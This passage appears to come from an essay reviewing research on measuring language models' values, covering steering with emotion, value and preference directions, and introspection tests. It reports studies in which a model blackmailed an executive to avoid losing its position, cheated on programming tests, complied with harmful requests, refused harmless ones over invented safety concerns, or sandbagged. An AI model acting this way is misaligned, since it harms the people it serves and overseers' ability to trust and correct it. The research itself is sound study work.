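Comparing only the finished models doesn't show when a change happened or what caused it. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved copies of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models throughout tuning and asked each copy 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified the replies as supporting, neutral or opposed.

The first stage of tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, had the most influence. When Llama 3 3B was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its probability of giving a neutral reply about immigration rose by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. When the same base model was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, the probability of a neutral reply rose by only 0.01 and that of a supportive reply by 0.15. Bhatia and colleagues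 attribute the neutrality to GPT-3.5, which wrote replies in WildChat and often avoided taking sides. Llama apparently learned to imitate those replies, so its neutrality is hard to see as a considered view about immigration.

The next stage, which trains a model to prefer some replies over others, usually changed the stances less, though one method still raised support on climate change by 0.27. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected replies in standard datasets often express nearly the same values, so the model has little to learn from comparing them. When they built a dataset in which the values clearly differed, this stage did change the models' stances. The effect of a training stage depends on its data, so a finding that one stage sets a model's values may not apply to another developer's models.

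A model's choices can have a different origin from its stances. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a later estimate. They measured each bias by comparing a model's choices with and without a cue meant to trigger it, so the model never had to describe itself. They then trained two base models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, on each other's tuning data as well as their own. If the tuning data caused the biases, models tuned on the same data should have shown similar biases.

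The patterns of bias grouped mainly by base model. A second comparison, with versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, gave the same result. OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as training text, so "pretraining" here covers all three.

The experiment complicates the second row of the table of outcomes, where only the tuned model shows the pattern. It shows that a tendency can first appear after tuning and still depend mostly on the base model. Before tuning, both main models scored close to zero on belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. After their original tuning, one measure of belief bias was −0.32 in OLMo and 0.50 in T5. Someone who saw only these scores would probably conclude that tuning had created the biases. Itzhak and colleagues argue that pretraining leaves a latent bias, which tuning then brings out or modifies. They infer the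 latent bias from how the models group and did not observe it inside them.

### A new disposition or a new self-presentation

Suppose that tuning lowers a model's rating of power from 3.5 to 2. A rating depends on the model's disposition, *D*, and on how it presents itself, *S*. In the simplest case, the two add up:

change in rating = change in *D* + change in *S*

The drop of 1.5 could come from *D*, *S* or both. Repeating the comparison with more models or questionnaires would give a more precise estimate of the drop but wouldn't separate *D* from *S*. Tuning is likely to change both, because developers reward assistants for what they do and for how they talk about themselves.

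A second measure can help if self-presentation affects it less. Suppose the researcher also scores the model's choices on the same scale, and this score depends on *D* and on a fraction *u* of *S*. The fraction is 0 if the model can't detect which choice people would approve of, and 1 if the approved choice is as easy to detect as it is on the questionnaire. The change in the choice score is then the change in *D* plus *u* times the change in *S*.

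If the choices move by only 0.3 and *u* is 0, the disposition changed by 0.3 and self-presentation by 1.2. If *u* is 0.2, self-presentation changed by the full 1.5 and the disposition didn't change. If *u* is 1, ratings and choices always move together, so comparing them can't separate disposition from self-presentation. The conclusion depends on how well the researcher has hidden which choice is approved.

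The calculation also needs a meaningful starting score, which a base model that can't use the scale doesn't provide. Comparing two tuned versions of the same base model avoids this problem. A developer could train one version only on modest self-descriptions and another only on tasks that require giving up control, then test both on new ratings and new choices. If training on self-descriptions changed only the ratings, the low power score would be a poor guide to how that model would manage a company's accounts. If it also changed choices that required giving something up and were nothing like the training examples, the training would have affected more than how the model describes itself. Either result would be more informative than a comparison with the base model, but neither would identify the internal state responsible. That limit also matters for evidence that good and bad outcomes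 begin to drive models' choices during preference training.

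## Changing internal states and watching the choices

Researchers can look for the internal state behind a model's choices by altering the numbers inside the model while it runs and checking whether its choices change. This comes closer than any questionnaire to testing validity in Borsboom's causal sense.

### Finding a direction and adding it

A model represents each word fragment, or token, as a long list of numbers called activations, and revises the list in a series of layers. Qwen 2.5 7B, a fairly small model, uses 3,584 numbers per token. To find the direction for a concept, researchers usually run texts with and without the concept through the model, then subtract the average activations for the texts without it from the average for the texts with it. Suppose the lists had only two numbers, and averaged (3, 5) for cheerful stories and (1, 5) for sad ones. The direction for cheerfulness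 would be (2, 0), where the second number is 0 because both averages have a 5 in that position.

Steering adds a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model reads or writes. For example, adding half the direction turns (2, 5) into (3, 5). Researchers usually express the strength as a fraction of the typical length of the activations, because adding too much makes the model write nonsense.

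The direction can represent more than the concept. If most of the cheerful stories take place outdoors, it will partly represent being outdoors. Researchers reduce this problem by removing the main patterns of variation found in neutral texts, though some unwanted content probably remains.

Any large disturbance might affect a model's choices, so researchers also try random directions of the same length. This test is easy to pass. Suppose a later layer bases the choice on a weighted sum of the activations, so that a direction's effect on the sum is proportional to its cosine with the weights. In 3,584 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√3584, or 0.017, so a direction with a cosine of only 0.3 would have about 18 times the effect. Almost any direction that the model uses for something might therefore have a larger effect than a random one. Steering with unrelated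 concepts, such as indoors and outdoors, is a stricter test of whether an effect is specific to the concept being studied.

Steering also changes what a model writes, and that text becomes part of the input for its later choices. A model steered towards fear might describe a room as menacing and later avoid the room because of the description. To rule this out, the researcher has to keep the text identical and change only the activations.

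### Emotion directions in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted 171 directions from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, one for each emotion word on a list from "afraid" to "worthless". The model wrote 1,200 short stories per emotion without using the emotion word. To get each direction, the researchers averaged the activations for that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all emotions.

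The directions are organized much like human emotion ratings. The main dimension separates pleasant from unpleasant emotions, and another separates intense from quiet ones. For the 45 emotions that also appear in a study of people, these dimensions correlated 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness (valence) and 0.66 with ratings of intensity (arousal). Sofroniew and colleagues aren't surprised by this, and expect that a simple embedding model might produce something similar from the stories or even from the emotion words alone. The match therefore has the same weakness as Schwartz's circle, because the meanings of the words alone may explain it.

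Their experiment on preferences is stronger evidence. They wrote 64 activities, asked the model to choose between every pair in both orders, and converted the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. They then steered the model while it read half of the activities, but not the other half. Adding the "blissful" direction raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" direction lowered them by 303.

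On the usual Elo scale, the chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>), where *d* is the lead in points. If the model would otherwise choose an activity half the time, it would choose it about 77% of the time when steered with "blissful" and about 15% of the time with "hostile". These effects are large but much smaller than the gap of 1,091 points between formatting data and being trusted. The steering was also strong, at half the typical length of the activations.

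Across 35 emotions, the size of the steering effect closely followed how well each direction had predicted the model's unsteered preferences (correlation 0.85). Neither a general disturbance nor recall of memorised answers would produce this pattern. But the model only stated which activity it would prefer, without having to carry it out or give anything up for it.

Steering also affected actions in simulated workplaces. An early version of the model played an email assistant that was about to lose its position and had evidence of an executive's affair. Without steering, it used blackmail 22% of the time. Steering toward "desperate" raised this rate and steering toward "calm" lowered it. The steering was at most a fifth as strong as in the preference experiments. In programming tasks that the model could pass only by cheating, steering toward "desperate" made it cheat more. According to Anthropic's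 *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research, the model's written reasoning sometimes stayed calm and methodical as it cheated, so the steering can't have worked only by making the model write desperate text and then act on it.

These directions respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters as well as those of the Assistant, and probes for a human who is speaking closely resemble those for the Assistant when it is speaking. The researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state tied to one character, but their best candidate rarely responded to anything emotionally relevant in ordinary documents. They conclude that the original directions mostly track whatever emotion matters for the next few words.

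This doesn't rule out a stable disposition, which need not always be active, just as a person who fears dogs isn't frightened all day. A model could have a lasting tendency, stored in its weights, to represent certain requests as distressing whenever they come up. But the direction captures only the concept of distress, not the tendency to apply it to particular requests.

### Default and prompted values

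Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, applied the method to Schwartz's values. They gave several models thousands of questions from real conversations, either with no instructions or with a system prompt such as "You value Stimulation". GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies by whether they expressed the value. Subtracting the averages gave two directions per value, one for expressing it by default and one for expressing it when prompted.

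The two directions partly overlap. To separate them, the researchers removed from each direction the part that points along the other:

**v**<sub>default only</sub> = **v**<sub>default</sub> − [(**v**<sub>default</sub> · **v**<sub>prompted</sub>) / (**v**<sub>prompted</sub> · **v**<sub>prompted</sub>)] **v**<sub>prompted</sub>

If the default direction were (3, 1) and the prompted one (2, 0), the fraction would be 6/4, or 1.5, and the remainder would be (3, 1) − (3, 0) = (0, 1). The table shows how steering with each direction changed Qwen 2.5 7B's expression of the value, averaged over ten values and five languages.

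| Direction added | Questionnaire ratings (6-point scale) | Free-form answers, graded by GPT-4o (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Default, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

The remainder of the prompted direction moves ratings more than three times as much as the remainder of the default direction, but moves free-form answers hardly any more. The researchers chose the steering layer and strength by their effect on the questionnaire, so it isn't surprising that ratings moved more overall, but that doesn't explain why only one of the remainders moved them so much.

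Obedience is a plausible explanation. For each value, Han and colleagues subtracted the default direction from the prompted one. The ten differences were similar to one another (average cosine 0.48), although the values are very different. They then steered the model with the average difference, under a system prompt that encouraged it to answer harmful requests. The success rate of these requests rose from 27% to 89% on one benchmark. So a value prompt seems to add, in part, a general readiness to follow instructions. A persona may rate power highly because it is following its prompt, with little change in how it would answer an open question.

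The part that the two directions share arranges the ten values in roughly Schwartz's order, but the difference between them does not. Because much of the circle comes from wording, this is weak evidence about dispositions. The researchers also tested the directions in text adventure games, where steering towards power increased power-seeking and harmful conduct, and steering towards benevolence reduced both. This is better evidence because the same directions changed both the questionnaire ratings and choices in a different kind of task.

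The default direction represents the difference between replies that express a value and replies that don't, so it doesn't measure how much a model cares about that value by default. Researchers could extract such a direction for hedonism from a model that almost never favours pleasure, as long as a few of its replies did.

### A direction learned from choices

Both of these studies derived their directions from text that expresses an emotion or a value. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used models' choices instead. They offered Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B pairs of tasks, such as maths problems, stories and harmful requests, and had the models choose which one to complete. They calculated a score for each task from these choices, then fitted a weighted sum of the activations to predict the scores, with the list of weights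 serving as the preference direction.

For new tasks, the predicted scores correlated with the actual ones at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When the researchers left out a whole topic, such as coding, the correlations for that topic were 0.83 and 0.87. An embedding model trained on the same scores did worse, so the direction contained more than a description of the task.

To test whether the direction affects Gemma's choices, the researchers added it to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. As they raised the strength from −6% to +6% of the typical activation length, Gemma went from choosing the steered task about 1% of the time to about 99%. This worked even for pairs with one harmful and one harmless task. A random direction of the same length had no effect.

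The same direction also controlled the choices of characters with very different tastes. One persona prompt described Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive tasks disgusting. The direction scored harmful replies 4.52 points below harmless ones with no persona, but 1.15 points above them with the Kross prompt. The embedding model kept scoring harmful replies lower, so the text alone can't easily explain the change. Steering moved the choices of six personas from about 5% to 95% on average, although the researchers had learned the direction from the default assistant.

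When Gilg and colleagues added the direction to a harmless task, Kross chose that task. If the direction only made a model follow its persona prompt more closely, strengthening it should have pushed Kross towards harmful tasks. The researchers also changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography, for example so that the character found talks on AI painfully dull instead of fascinating. In 36 of 40 comparisons, the task related to that sentence had the largest change in score of the 50 tasks. The direction evidently tracks how good a task is for the character the model is currently playing.

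Simulation predicts this result. The result also counts against approval as the source, since few people would approve of Kross's preferences. But it makes the direction poor evidence of a preference belonging to the whole system, and the researchers found no sign that all the characters share a fixed set of preferences.

The direction also clearly separated true statements from false ones, which suggests that it may represent something broader than preference, such as a general sense of whether something is good or right to say. When the researchers added it throughout the model's input and output, compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 65%. At the positive extreme, Gemma also turned down work that it described as beneath it, and at the negative extreme it refused harmless requests because of invented safety concerns.

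The result may not hold for all models, since the same steering methods produced no comparable effect in Qwen 3.5 122B. When the researchers trained that model to be a sadist instead of prompting it, the assistant's direction barely predicted the sadist's preferences (correlation −0.10), and the sadist's direction barely predicted the assistant's (0.05). In the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, a direction from the standard model did carry over to characters created by training. Characters' preferences may be more separate in larger models, but two models are too few to establish this.

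### A "value" that isn't a preference

A direction in a model's internal states can affect behaviour and be called "value" without representing the model's preferences. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, use "value" in the reinforcement learning sense, meaning how likely the current course of action is to succeed. They extracted a direction from conversations in which a model tries to guess a hidden rule, by comparing the text just before and just after the model satisfies the rule.

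Strengthening this direction in Qwen 3 8B made the model more confident in its answers to maths problems and less likely to stop and correct itself. It also wrote shorter code with fewer comments. The researchers then trained 50 copies of the model to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit". The direction became more active when these models used their preferred word, and using the word in a programming task made them explain their code less.

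When the researchers strengthened the direction on one of the options in the user's message, the model didn't choose that option more often. They conclude that the direction reflects the model's confidence in what it is doing. Without this test, the earlier results could easily have led a researcher to mistake that confidence for a preference.

### Two meaningless zones

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) designed an experiment in which the options have no meaning of their own and the text gives no sign of the steering. They built a valence direction from 448 short passages about good and bad states, such as relief and dread, after removing patterns common in neutral passages.

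In the first design, a model "visits" two places with arbitrary names, such as Zone W6 and Zone H0, six times each. On each visit it writes a few sentences about its present experience. The researchers steer it only during visits to one zone, then switch the steering off and ask it to choose a zone to continue in. Positive steering produced descriptions of birdsong and greenery, while negative steering produced descriptions of flickering lights and crushing silence. The models tended to choose the nicer zone. They still did so when given the same transcript without steering, so the words alone were enough to affect the choice.

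The second design removes the influence of the words. It relies on the cache, a store of intermediate results that a model keeps for every token it has read. The model consults this store whenever it produces a new token. Normally the text completely determines the cache, but steering can change the cache while leaving the text alone. The procedure is as follows:

1. The model writes all 12 descriptions without steering.
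2. The researchers randomly pick one zone to condition.
3. They run the finished transcript through the model again and add the valence direction only during the turns about that zone.
4. They switch the steering off and ask the model to choose.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 without steering and compare the results.

The outcome is the choice margin, ln *p*<sub>S</sub> − ln *p*<sub>U</sub>, where *p*<sub>S</sub> is the probability of naming the conditioned zone and *p*<sub>U</sub> that of naming the other. In one session with OLMo 2 32B, the margin was 1.78 without steering and 3.53 with full positive steering. Counting only the two names, the probability of choosing the conditioned zone rose from 86% to 97%. The model would probably have chosen that zone anyway, because without steering it described the zone as having fireplaces and fresh tea, while the other zone resembled a laboratory.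 The effect of steering is therefore the 1.75 increase in the margin.

Across 160 sessions, the margin rose steadily as steering went from strongly negative to strongly positive. Berg and Kaiser found robust effects of this kind in five of seven models, the exceptions being Qwen 3 32B and Gemma 3 27B. Gilg and colleagues could control the Gemma model's choices almost completely, so adding a direction to an option as the model reads it evidently differs from leaving a trace in its memory of a place.

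Steering might make a zone's name more likely as an answer to any question. To check, the researchers also asked which zone the model would rather avoid. If steering makes the zone more attractive by *s* and its name more likely in general by *h*, the margin changes by *s* + *h* for the question about where to continue and by −*s* + *h* for the question about what to avoid. Half the difference between these changes is *s*. On this combined measure, the valence direction had a larger effect than any of 24 random directions in all seven models. However, in Qwen 3 32B the effect came entirely from the question about avoiding, and in Gemma it shrank at the highest doses.

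Other checks addressed further explanations:

| Possible explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any meaningful direction would do | Steer with indoor/outdoor, large/small and fast/slow | Smaller effects than valence in the five models |
| Steering damages the memory of the text | Ask the model to repeat a passage word for word | Accuracy stayed about the same in five of seven models |
| The effect depends on the descriptions | Replace each description with an empty reply | Effect remained positive in all seven models |

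The unrelated concepts are a useful control, but an easy one to pass, because none of them is clearly good or bad. A direction for "safe" or "correct" would have been a harder test. If it changed the choices just as much, the effect would reflect approval in general rather than anything resembling pleasure or distress.

### When valence begins to affect choices

Berg and Kaiser repeated the experiment with copies of OLMo saved at four stages of training. In the base model, the steered cache had almost no effect on choice. The effect was still small after the model learned to imitate example replies. It reached roughly its final size during direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely.

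The valence direction hardly changed during training. Directions extracted separately at each stage had cosines of at least 0.995 with one another. The model apparently already represented good and bad states after pretraining, and preference training connected that representation to its choices. Berg and Kaiser suggest that the model learned to associate positive representations with the replies its training favoured, much as animals learn through reward.

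This result separates knowing about a state from acting on it, which comparisons of questionnaire scores can't do. But it has a simpler explanation. The visible descriptions also had little effect on the base model's choices. If the model didn't prefer a pleasant garden to a terrifying corridor just after reading about both, it may not have understood that it was supposed to choose. Preference training could then have increased both effects by improving how the model handled the question.

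Base models can show preferences in other formats. In Sofroniew and colleagues' study, the base version of Claude ranked the 64 activities much as the tuned version did, except that the tuned version ranked harmful and unsafe activities lower. Researchers would need to give OLMo's base model a question it can demonstrably answer to tell whether tuning created a new link between valence and choice or improved the model's grasp of the task.

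### Removing a negative state

Choosing a zone has no consequences for the model. In a further experiment, Berg and Kaiser let OLMo control the steering itself. They told it that they were applying an "adjustment" to its processing but didn't explain what the adjustment did. After two turns with the adjustment, OLMo got tools to apply or clear it, and had eight opportunities to use them.

The model used the tool to clear the adjustment on about 35% of turns with full negative steering and about 21% at half strength. The rate was only 4–5% for positive steering and about 7% for random directions, so the model wasn't just clearing adjustments regardless of their direction. In one conversation, it said it had no personal experiences and cleared the adjustment in the same reply, and a questionnaire would have recorded only the denial.

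The model seldom chose positive steering. After exposure to the full positive dose, it used the tool to apply the adjustment at the first opportunity in 13.5% of conversations, compared with 6.5% after exposure to random directions. But with no steering beforehand, it tried the tool in 10% of conversations, and the difference between 10% and 13.5% could easily be chance.

This experiment is less tightly controlled than the one with the zones. The steering was still active while the model chose whether to remove it, so it could have directly made the word "reset" more likely. The model could also have been reacting to the text it had written under negative steering. If its replies were getting worse, restoring its normal settings would make sense whether or not it had any aversion to the state. The experiment tested only OLMo, and using the tool carried no penalty. In a study by Tagliabue,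 Dung and Berg, which Berg and Kaiser cite, removing a pain-related direction did make the model do worse at its task, and steering along that direction still changed how the model used the tool.

### Whose experience was it?

If steering gave a model a good or bad experience of its own, the effect should depend on who had the experience. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the transcripts so that someone called Maya visited the zones, and asked the model which zone it would choose for itself. Steering during Maya's visits moved the model's choice about as much as steering during its own. The ratio of the two effects was 1.08 in OLMo, 1.01 in Qwen 2.5 32B and 0.99 in Llama 3.1 8B. Ratios ranged from 0.64 to 1.22 across different wordings of the question, and steering during the model's own visits did not consistently have a larger effect.

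When both visitors appeared in the same conversation, the model's own visits counted for somewhat more than Maya's, which had 88% as much effect in OLMo and 80% in Qwen. But Maya's visits counted for more when the model predicted her choice, so the model seems to give extra weight to the experience of whoever is choosing.

Berg and Kaiser also asked the model what Sam, who had never been to either zone and had no information about them, would choose. Steering changed the model's predictions for Sam at least as much as it changed the model's choices for itself. They conclude that the model mainly treats the steered state as a property of the zone, which then looks good or bad to anyone.

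The steering may have changed what the zones mean to the model without changing its preferences. Similarly, a guest might avoid a hotel because she or Maya slept badly there, and expect Sam to avoid it too. Her choice shows that she prefers good hotels to bad ones. If someone secretly changed her memory of the hotel, she would choose differently but have the same preferences. The recall test doesn't rule out such a change in the model, since a person can repeat a description of a room word for word and still remember the room as unpleasant.

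A model that consistently chooses what it represents as good has a very general disposition, and because the text was fixed, we know the model doesn't need visible cues to act on it. Since characters share the concept of "pleasant", the concept isn't evidence that the assistant has preferences. But the sharing doesn't show that the assistant has none, because people also use one concept of "pleasant" both for their own choices and for predicting other people's.

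### Changing an option or changing a value

The difference between altering an option and altering a value can be made exact. Suppose a model scores each option by multiplying how much of each quality it offers by how much weight the model gives that quality, and then adding up the results:

score = *w*<sub>power</sub> × power + *w*<sub>help</sub> × helpfulness

The model that manages a company's accounts can keep its administrator access (power 3, helpfulness 2) or hand it back (power 0, helpfulness 4). If the model gives power a weight of 0 and helpfulness a weight of 1, keeping access scores 2 and handing it back scores 4. A researcher can reverse the choice by steering on the words "keep access" enough to add 3 points to that option, for a score of 5. Raising the weight of power from 0 to 1 would also give keeping access a score of 5.

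The two interventions have the same effect on this choice but not on others. Suppose the model could also take control of a supplier's account, which scores 3 on power and 2 on helpfulness. Steering on "keep access" leaves this option's overall value at 2 because it doesn't change what the model values. Raising the weight of power does change what the model values, so it lifts this option to 5 and also raises every other option that offers control.

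Sofroniew, Gilg and Berg and their colleagues steered on particular options, so their results on preferences mostly concern how good an option seems. Han and colleagues steered with a value throughout the text, which is closer to changing how much weight the model gives that value, and the adventure games suggest that the effect extends beyond the questionnaire. But the steered model might have taken power-seeking to be what the game called for. A stronger test would use options that the researchers had not steered on and that never mention power, and check whether choices shift in proportion to how much control each option offers.

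A questionnaire is valid in the causal sense only if the same weight also influences the ratings. If raising it made the accounts model keep access but left its rating of the portrait about power at 2, the rating would measure something else. If both changed, the researchers would still need to show that the weight matters when nobody interferes with it. An intervention can change behavior without revealing its usual cause, as when alcohol makes a cautious person reckless.

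Removing a direction is more informative here than adding it, because removing it should weaken the preferences that depend on it. The result can still be inconclusive, because Gilg and colleagues found several independent directions that predict the same preferences, and a model might keep its preferences after losing any one of them. Researchers also have no separate record of how much weight an ordinary assistant gives to power, so they can't check whether they have found the right state.

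## Tests in which the right answer is known

Nobody knows how much an ordinary assistant values power, but researchers can train a model to have a particular disposition and then check whether a measure detects it. People check kitchen scales the same way, by weighing something whose weight they already know.

The training examples should show the behavior without describing it, or the model could repeat the description. Researchers also have to check the model's choices in new cases to confirm that the training worked. They have to ask a copy without this training the same questions too, because it might give the right answers anyway.

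### Random preferences

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between two options on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth always chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, and each character had a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute, so nobody could guess the character's preferences.

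Suppose Macbeth's weights were −60 for ceiling height, +20 for natural light and 0 for everything else (invented numbers). A condo that scores 0.9 for height and 0.2 for light gets −54 + 4, or −50. One that scores 0.3 and 0.5 gets −18 + 10, or −8, so Macbeth chooses the second condo. The models received 50 choices like this per character, without the weights.

The researchers then used 50 new choices per character to estimate the weights each model was actually using. These estimates correlated 0.84 with the intended weights in GPT-4o and 0.87 in GPT-4o mini, so the training had mostly worked. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The table shows how well the answers correlated with the weights the trained models used.

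| Who gave the reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Model trained on choices, then on accurate reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The highest figure Plunkett and colleagues know of for people describing their own decisions is about 0.80. Simulation can explain the models' success, since the models were describing Macbeth's preferences. The test rules out recall, wording and approval as explanations, because a dislike of high ceilings was as likely as a liking for them and no answer was more respectable than another.

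It is also unclear whether the weights caused the reports. Plunkett and colleagues point out that training on choices may have separately taught the models to describe those choices correctly, without any "looking inward". If so, the reports would be accurate but not valid in Borsboom's causal sense.

### Describing a trained tendency

The method comes from *Tell me about yourself* (2025), in which Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of broader tendencies, such as taking or avoiding risks. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the models could report these tendencies with significant accuracy, although nothing in the conversation indicated them. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) describes another result from Betley and colleagues, in which models trained to write insecure code produced descriptions such as "The code I write is insecure".

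*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) produced self-descriptions of this kind with a very small change to a model. It trained a single rank-1 adapter, a small add-on that can push a layer's output in only one direction. One steering vector also reproduced the full effect on behaviour. This makes it more plausible that behaviour and self-description share a cause, although a single change could also affect each separately. The internal representations were specific to each subject, which is evidence against models having a general ability to monitor themselves.

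Self-descriptions can also change back. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models described themselves as more harmful after training made them more harmful, and as less harmful after further training corrected them. The effect was strong in models trained on trivia and weaker in models trained on code. This is evidence that self-reports can track conduct, but simulation explains it easily, because training that switches a model between a nasty and a decent character would produce the same result.

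### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can report facts about itself that another model couldn't learn from its behavior. They gave a model a prompt such as "Near the summits of Mount" and asked about a property of the answer it would give, for example its second letter. If the model would have answered "Fuji", the correct reply is "u".

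Models were bad at predicting their own behaviour at first. GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of task rose from 32.6% to 49.4% after it was trained on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. The researchers then trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, but GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. Extra training examples didn't close the gap between predicting oneself and predicting another model.

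They also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Afterwards, GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although this training included no questions about GPT-4o itself.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* objects that a model may predict its own answers better than another model does merely because the two differ in their training data or built-in tendencies. Binder and colleagues themselves suggest a modest mechanism, in which the model works out its answer internally and then reads off the letter it was asked about. That works for a single word but not for a tendency that shows only across many situations.

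Their negative results fit this explanation. Models couldn't beat a simple guess when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. Llama correctly predicted whether it would change its answer after a challenge from the user 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o correctly predicted Llama's behavior 76.5% of the time. Llama therefore had no advantage over an outsider in predicting this form of sycophancy, which is much closer to a disposition than the second letter of a word is.

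### Dispositions that nobody planted

A measure that detects a trait researchers have just trained into a model may still miss traits the model picked up incidentally. Narrow training produces a strong, recent and fairly isolated change, whereas an assistant's attitude to power could come from millions of unrelated documents.

Plunkett and colleagues have some evidence that success carries over to new cases. Training on accurate reports also improved the models' reports about 100 new characters, for whom they had learned no special weights, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o mini. But common ideas about which cereal Jean Valjean would like could shape both the choice and the report, so another model might guess the weights nearly as well.

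In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models to have known quirks, then trained one adapter that makes such models describe their quirks. The adapter produced correct descriptions of two hidden behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers when the behaviours were added after the adapter was trained, but in 8% and 10% when they had been in the underlying model all along.

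The adapter also produces many false alarms. It described deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers from two models that did underperform on purpose, and in 15.8% of answers from similar models that didn't. The likelihood ratio for one such answer is therefore only about 2.1.

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied side effects of ordinary training in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They downloaded 213 models that other people had adapted for their own purposes and measured whether each had become safer or riskier on topics such as weapons and fraud. In one test, when asked directly, the models based on Qwen 3 14B gave the right direction of change only 12.9% of the time, and those based on Gemma 3 12B did so 29.4% of the time. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 64.6% and 53.7%, respectively.

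A specially designed adapter raised accuracy to 72.6% and 60.6% on models it was not trained on. When the topics were also new, accuracy was 56.3% and 51.9%, compared with 48.4% and 51.0% for always giving the most common answer. A classifier that uses the models' activations was competitive with the adapters. The models evidently contain some information about side effects that a plain question doesn't elicit.

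The most discouraging result concerns models that researchers hadn't altered. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured nine kinds of behaviour in nine models, three of which they also ran with reasoning switched on. One test recorded how often a model gave up a correct answer under pressure in each academic subject. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly predicted a rate of 0% for every subject. The table shows how well different predictions tracked behaviour on average.

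| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's account of itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's account of itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's account of "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' accounts of themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

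A model's self-reports thus predicted its behaviour no better than its answers about AI systems in general did. On some tests, all the models behaved alike, so there was little model-specific behaviour to predict. On others, such as tests of whether agents follow company policy, most of the reliable variation was specific to each model, but the self-reports still didn't predict it. Asking about "you" instead of AI agents in general mainly made the answers more flattering, lowering predicted rates of harmful behaviour by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

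Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the recorded behaviour, but the training changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before training.

These results are compatible with those of Plunkett and colleagues, whose models had learned compact preferences for named characters. But they mean a developer can't assume that an ordinary assistant will be as accurate as the score from such a calibration suggests.

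### Chatbots with designed personalities

Designers can also give a chatbot a personality and check whether its questionnaire scores match the personality users perceive. For *Can LLM "Self-report"?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) created 500 chatbots with different personalities, gave them human personality questionnaires and had people talk to them. The chatbots' scores correlated only weakly with the personalities users perceived and with the overall quality of the interaction.

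Users' impressions are an imperfect standard, because a conversation about a narrow task may give a chatbot little chance to seem outgoing or anxious. Zou and colleagues found that the task affected the assessment. Still, we would expect weak correlations if the design shaped the chatbots' self-descriptions more than their conversation, much as Han and colleagues found that persona prompts changed ratings more than behaviour.

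### Four copies of one model

Comparing a version trained on modest self-descriptions with one trained on giving up control becomes more informative with two further versions, one with both kinds of training and one with neither. Suppose a researcher wants to know what ratings of power measure, and makes four copies of one model:

- the conduct copy learns from tasks in which an assistant hands back access it no longer needs and never comments on itself;
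- the self-description copy learns from conversations in which an assistant says that it has little interest in power, but never has any to give up;
- the combined copy learns from both;
- the control copy learns from the same amount of neutral text.

All four then rate portraits that were not in the training text. With invented ratings on the six-point scale, a few possible results are:

| What the ratings reflect | Control | Conduct | Self-description | Combined |
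|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | 3.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Self-presentation | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Some of each | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

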